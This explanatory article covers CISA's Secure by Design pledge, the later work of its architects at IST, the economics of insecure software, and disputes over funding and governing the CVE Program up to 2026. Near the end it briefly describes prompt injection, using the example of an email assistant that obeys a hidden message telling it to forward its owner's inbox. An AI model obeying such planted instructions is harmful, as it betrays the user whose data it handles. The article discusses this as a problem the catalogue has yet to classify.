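She was also interested in safety ratings. She told Forcepoint that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety had found that a five-star rating brought more customers to a car, and thought something similar might work for software, though she didn't yet know what it would look like. (The stars actually come from a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The institute gives its own awards.)

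The comparison with car safety shows that an industry can stop blaming its customers and redesign its products. But even Resilient Cyber's *Secure by Design Delusions*, which was sympathetic, warned that the comparison has limits. Attackers constantly study software to find ways round its protections, and nobody does that with seat belts. Governments could also tell whether safer car designs were working by counting road deaths, but there is no equally good measure for software. And Congress made car safety standards compulsory, so the history of cars is a better argument for regulation than for a pledge.

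Customers may also care less about security than the plan requires. CISA's advisers expected to find that security failures drive customers away, but found little evidence that they do. Target lost 40 million card records in 2013 and was still one of the ten biggest US retailers in 2024. SolarWinds had over 300,000 customers both when its compromise came to light in 2020 and in 2024. The advisers suggested that customers stay because switching is expensive and because they often assume a company will be more careful after a breach, whether or not it changes anything.

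These examples aren't conclusive, because the committee chose companies that had survived, and Target is a retailer, not a software vendor. Its members wanted a study of three to five years to find out how customers really behave. They also questioned the claim that fixing a flaw after release costs 100 times more than fixing it during design. Software companies often attribute this figure to an IBM institute, but the institute seems to have been an internal programme that ended in the 1980s. Fixing flaws early probably does save money, but nobody had good figures to show a finance director.

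### Could a voluntary scheme work?

*CISA's security-by-design initiative is at risk*, a TechCrunch opinion piece from July 2023, anticipated many of these problems. It supported the initiative but argued that CISA faced a dilemma. Companies and local governments work with the agency because it is a trusted partner and not a regulator. CISA could lose that trust if it tried to force companies to change, but without any force it might not be able to change their incentives.

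They wanted CISA to define good practices and leave enforcement to bodies with legal powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission, while the White House coordinated the work. They also warned that CISA had only 18 months before a new presidential term began in January 2025, and that the largest vendors "can afford to wait".

Zabierek was more optimistic when she spoke to Forcepoint later that year. She hoped companies would act because it was the right thing to do, but accepted that they also needed incentives. She said one of the biggest questions people had asked CISA was "who's going to pay for it?", and she didn't yet have an answer. She expected momentum among customers, universities, think tanks and software makers to create a new norm. CISA could point reluctant companies to competitors that had already changed. As an example, she cited a separate pledge for companies that sell software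 to schools, which had grown from five or six signatories to 11.

Peer pressure of this kind probably helped the main pledge grow quickly. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chaired a House hearing on the initiative in December 2024, said the initiative had worked because it was voluntary. In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Design vs. Default* (2025), the record of that hearing, he argued that companies would stop cooperating if the government imposed requirements they couldn't meet. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, also praised the pledge but wanted to examine the limits of a scheme with no enforcement. Garbarino's argument explains well why so many companies signed, but it is weaker as evidence that their products became safer, which was the pledge's purpose.

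The critics' prediction came partly true. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft all signed at the start, so the largest vendors didn't simply wait. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that CISA had wanted firmer commitments and softened them after industry executives pushed back. Many companies feared that the agency was trying to regulate them by other means. They had some reason to worry. Axios' *CISA lays out how to practice secure-by-design* reported that observers saw the guidance as a step towards making software companies legally liable for flaws.

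That step had not happened by January 2025, when Donald Trump returned to office. Cybersecurity Dive reported that BSA, a lobbying group for software companies, urged his administration in March to stop "quasi-regulatory actions" on cybersecurity but did not name Secure by Design.

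## After government: the software market and the catalogue of flaws

Zabierek and Lord announced on 21 April 2025 that they were leaving CISA. Cable had left in January, so the agency was losing all three senior advisers behind Secure by Design. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Zabierek and Lord were taking the Trump administration's deferred-resignation offer, which let federal employees resign but stay on the payroll for a while. Nextgov wrote that neither had said whether they accepted an exit offer. Cybersecurity Dive is probably right, because Zabierek told colleagues in an email that she would keep working until CISA put her on administrative leave.

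She called the post her "dream job" and leaving it "one of the toughest decisions of my career". According to CyberScoop's *Multiple top CISA officials behind 'Secure by Design' resign*, neither she nor Lord gave a reason. The cuts at CISA may have been part of the reason. Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security, wanted a "more nimble" agency with a narrower mission, and officials accused CISA of using its work on online disinformation to target conservatives. Nextgov thought the planned cuts went well beyond that work. CISA had just told hundreds of staff that it had dropped one tool for finding network intruders and would soon retire another.

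Bridget Bean, the acting director, said CISA would still press companies to build security in from the start, so that consumers didn't have to bear the consequences of bad design. She also said, vaguely, that the agency's approaches would "evolve". A person familiar with the project told Cybersecurity Dive that CISA might renew the pledge but give it so few resources that it effectively ended. The description of Zabierek and Lord's own session at BSides Las Vegas that August included the question "Is it dead?" about the programme. How much CISA did under the Secure by Design name between then and late 2026 remains uncertain.

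### The Institute for Security and Technology and LZX Consulting

By then Zabierek and Lord had moved the work to a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). MeriTalk reported that Zabierek announced the move on 24 July 2025. She became IST's senior vice president for the Future of Digital Security. She said she wanted to shift responsibility "away from individuals and onto the structures that shape outcomes", which restated the main idea of Secure by Design.

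She held the vice presidency for about six months at most. She still had the title in a paper from October 2025 and in a podcast from 4 November, but a conference programme that the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) published on 28 January 2026 lists her as a senior adjunct advisor. Her IST biography also names her as president and founder of LZX Consulting, but gives no founding date or clients. She may have started the firm when she gave up the vice presidency.

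The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) programme *Active Defense, the Congressional Agenda, Teen Hackers, and Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026) lists her in two sessions at the RSA Conference in March. One was about building communities in cybersecurity. The other, "A Fortnight w/o Water: Is Secure By Design Too Late for Lifeline Functions?", was a debate on 24 March with Josh Corman, who works on public safety at IST. Its premise was that state-backed hackers were already inside American critical infrastructure, that a crisis over Taiwan could come in 2027, and that it might be too late to secure the devices that run services such as water.

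This is a serious problem for Secure by Design. A manufacturer can build a safer pump controller this year, but a water utility may keep its old one for another 15 years. Another session at the same conference was about why industrial sites still run Windows XP, which Microsoft released in 2001. Better design protects these sites only when they replace their equipment. Until then, they need other measures, such as disconnecting the most exposed devices or practising how to run the plant by hand.

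### Why the market produces insecure software

In her interview with Data Security Decoded, Zabierek said insecure software is more an economic problem than a technical one. Developers already know how to prevent many common flaws. She described the companies as rational actors, not bad ones, in a "misaligned" market that gives them little reward for preventing them.

Part of her explanation was that software is a credence good, economists' term for a product whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. Her example was a car repair, since the owner often can't tell whether the mechanic fixed the fault. She wanted to turn software into an experience good, whose quality becomes clear with use, like a meal or a Broadway show. Ideally it would then become a search good, which buyers can judge before paying, as they can judge a shirt by feeling the cloth and reading the label.

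Suppose a dental practice is choosing between two programs for its patient records. One costs $4,000 a year. The other costs $5,000 because its maker spent money removing whole classes of vulnerability. They look the same in the demonstrations, so the practice buys the cheaper one. Three years later, nothing seems to have gone wrong, but the dentists can't tell whether the program was secure, nobody attacked it, or somebody copied the patient files without leaving a trace. The maker of the more secure program has lost a sale and has less reason to keep paying for security.

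The program would be closer to an experience good if its maker told customers about every serious flaw, what caused it and how long the repair took. After a year or two, the dentists would have some idea whether they had chosen badly. It would be a search good if both programs came with reliable, independent test results that the dentists could compare before buying. The maker of the more expensive program could then show them what the extra $1,000 was for.

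Zabierek accepted that nobody yet has the criteria and benchmarks for this. They would be harder to produce than a clothing label because an update can change a program a week after somebody tests it. Better information would also solve only part of the problem. If thieves take the dental records, the patients suffer much of the harm, so a practice might still buy the cheaper program knowing it is weaker. Changing that would take legal liability or minimum standards as well as a label.

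### The comparison with aviation

She also told Data Security Decoded about visiting the Museum of Flight in Seattle, which has an exhibit on safety by design. Flying was once very dangerous. It became safe because investigators systematically studied crashes and defects, and the industry used what they learned to prevent the same failures in other aircraft. Government and passengers also pushed for this. She thought software could follow the same path. Two fellows of her Cyber Project at Harvard had already published a study of the idea in 2021.

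The comparison has the same weakness as her earlier one with cars, in that software has deliberate attackers. Crashes are also hard to hide, whereas a company may not notice a break-in for months, or may keep quiet about it. Aviation also didn't rely on voluntary study, since regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers and official investigators can demand evidence.

Still, the comparison with aviation works well for recurring defects. SQL injection has the same cause whoever exploits it, so a developer who removes the cause protects customers even against attackers nobody has identified yet. Defenders can't eliminate a problem as completely as aircraft engineers sometimes can, but they can stop repeating old mistakes. To do that across an industry, they need good records of what went wrong.

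### CVE at a Crossroads

The CVE Program is the closest thing software has to such records. In *CVE at a Crossroads*, Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek (2025) argued that the program needed a new structure. Nick Leiserson, of IST, had worked at the White House Office of the National Cyber Director.

Before the catalogue began in 1999, each security company used its own names for flaws. One company's database listed a flaw from 1991 as "nfs-guess", another company's scanner listed it as "NFS file handle guessing check", and an official advisory covered it together with other flaws under a third title. Defenders had to read the descriptions to work out that these were the same flaw. The catalogue solved this by giving each flaw a shared identifier. Today hundreds of organisations, mostly software makers, assign identifiers for flaws in their own areas.

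The US government has always paid for the catalogue, and MITRE runs it under a contract with CISA. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that the money would run out the next day. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reported that CISA extended the contract late that night. The extension lasted about 11 months. Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, later said there had been "no funding issue", only a problem with contract administration. Leiserson and colleagues also blamed administrative delays, but they worried mainly that the programme had one sponsor and no reserves, so a delay in one department could stop a service people around the world use.

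They also found that the programme's budget isn't public and that its board, which is supposed to set strategy, can't make MITRE do anything. Some board members have served since 1999. Many records lack basic details, partly because the system accepts free text where it should require a fixed format. Buyers can't reliably look up every known flaw in a product, which makes it harder to judge software before paying for it.

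The paper's main proposal was to separate the identifiers from everything else governments do with them. A new legal body, the Global Vulnerability Catalog, would issue the identifiers and maintain the records. National or regional programmes would build their own services on top of these records. If a researcher found a flaw in a Japanese-made pump controller, the global catalogue would give it a number for everyone to use, name the affected product, describe the flaw and link to public information. Japan's programme might translate the record and work with the manufacturer. The American one might warn that attackers were using the flaw against utilities and order federal agencies to patch it.

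Leiserson and colleagues wanted a board with fixed terms, real authority over money and management, and members from other governments, industry, academia and civil society. Several governments and philanthropies would provide most of the funding. Companies could contribute, but many would rather leave it to others, because their money would also help their competitors. It would be worse if a company did gain an advantage by paying, because the company might influence how the catalogue recorded flaws in its products.

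They wanted a slow transition that would keep all the existing records and avoid any interruption. They asked the US government to give up control in exchange for other countries sharing the programme's costs, but they couldn't say how much those countries would have to contribute because CISA and MITRE hadn't published the figures.

### CISA's case for staying in charge

CISA had already argued for the opposite on 10 September 2025, a month before the IST paper came out. In *The Mandate, Mission, and Momentum to lead the CVE Program*, Nick Andersen, then the agency's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, wrote that national cyber defence requires a "government-led system for vulnerability identification". He thought private owners would put their shareholders ahead of national security, and that a fragmented system would endanger American lives. He said CISA was a neutral steward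 and answered to the American people.

Both sides wanted more complete, accurate and timely records, better technology and more international participation, and CISA promised to keep the data free. They disagreed about who should be in charge of the catalogue and whether other governments should help govern it or only take part.

Andersen's warning about private owners isn't a strong argument against the IST plan, which relies mainly on public money and limits what industry can pay. Answering to the American people also doesn't make CISA neutral in the eyes of a German or Japanese agency. Continuity is his better argument, because the US government has kept the catalogue running since 1999, while a board of many governments could be slow to decide and late to pay.

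### What happened in 2026

CISA kept control. In March, Brumfield reported in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* that the agency and MITRE had renegotiated the contract to remove the approaching expiry date. Her sources said the programme now seemed to have a protected line in CISA's budget. According to minutes quoted in a copy of her article on longform.social, the board was told in January that there would be "no funding cliff in March". The renegotiation dealt with the immediate danger but left the catalogue with a single sponsor and probably made reform seem less urgent.

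In Congress, the Democratic representatives Delia Ramirez and George Whitesides proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would have written CISA's authority over the programme into law, set up a 15-member board and let the programme accept voluntary foreign funding. Tod Beardsley, a member of the existing board, wrote on the security company runZero's blog that CISA's director would appoint the rotating members, who could include foreign officials. He liked the idea of a board with the power to order improvements, but worried that overt US government control might encourage other countries to build their own systems, the outcome Leiserson and colleagues most wanted to avoid.

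Beardsley wrote that the House Rules Committee had cleared the amendment in late June, but that the House then voted down the rule for debating the whole bill. Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026) reported in August that the committee had not selected the amendment for a vote. Both accounts may be right if the committee left the amendment out when it tried again in July.

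Other countries gained a larger role in running the catalogue than in governing it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began supervising a group of European organisations that assign identifiers, and in August it said it wanted the same operational rank as CISA and MITRE. But the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) list only two government bodies among September's attendees, CISA and the American standards institute NIST.

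At that meeting, the board discussed records that combine several flaws under one identifier. It planned to make separate identifiers compulsory and to draw up penalties for organisations that break the rules, up to removal from the programme. These plans are more concrete than CISA's plan for a "Quality Era", published on 23 September. In *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026), critics said that CISA's plan did nothing about the growing share of records without a machine-readable product name, and that the agency could already publish many of the measurements it was proposing. *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that Lindsey Cerkovnik, the official who oversaw much of this work, was about to leave.

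### AI and the catalogue

*CVE at a Crossroads* discusses AI only briefly. In a footnote, Zabierek and her co-authors expected AI-written code to increase the number of flaws in the short term. Citing tests by the security company Veracode, they wrote that as of mid-2025 the code models produced was becoming only slightly more secure. They also wrote that AI was helping experienced engineers finish coding tasks faster and making it easier for other people to build working applications. They thought AI code review might eventually help reduce the number of flaws.

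Leiserson and colleagues were also unsure how the catalogue should handle flaws in AI models. In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in text that a model will read. For example, an email assistant might obey a message telling it to forward its owner's inbox. There may be no faulty line of code to repair, and the same trick may work on several models. The programme had set up an AI working group, but Leiserson and colleagues found its guidance unclear and counted only two records in the database under the relevant categories. They asked whether a weakness caused by poor training should get a CVE number, and left the question open for the new catalogue.

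The number of records did rise. Starks reported more than 67,000 new ones in 2026 by mid-September, with AI contributing to the increase. AI also finds flaws that people wrote years ago, and the total includes these as well as flaws in AI-written code, so the rise doesn't prove that AI-written code is to blame. Cerkovnik told Government Executive that CISA was starting a pilot in which selected AI companies could assign identifiers to flaws their own models discover. Leiserson and colleagues had already complained that the programme didn't explain how it admits organisations that report flaws in other people's software, and the pilot makes that question more pressing.
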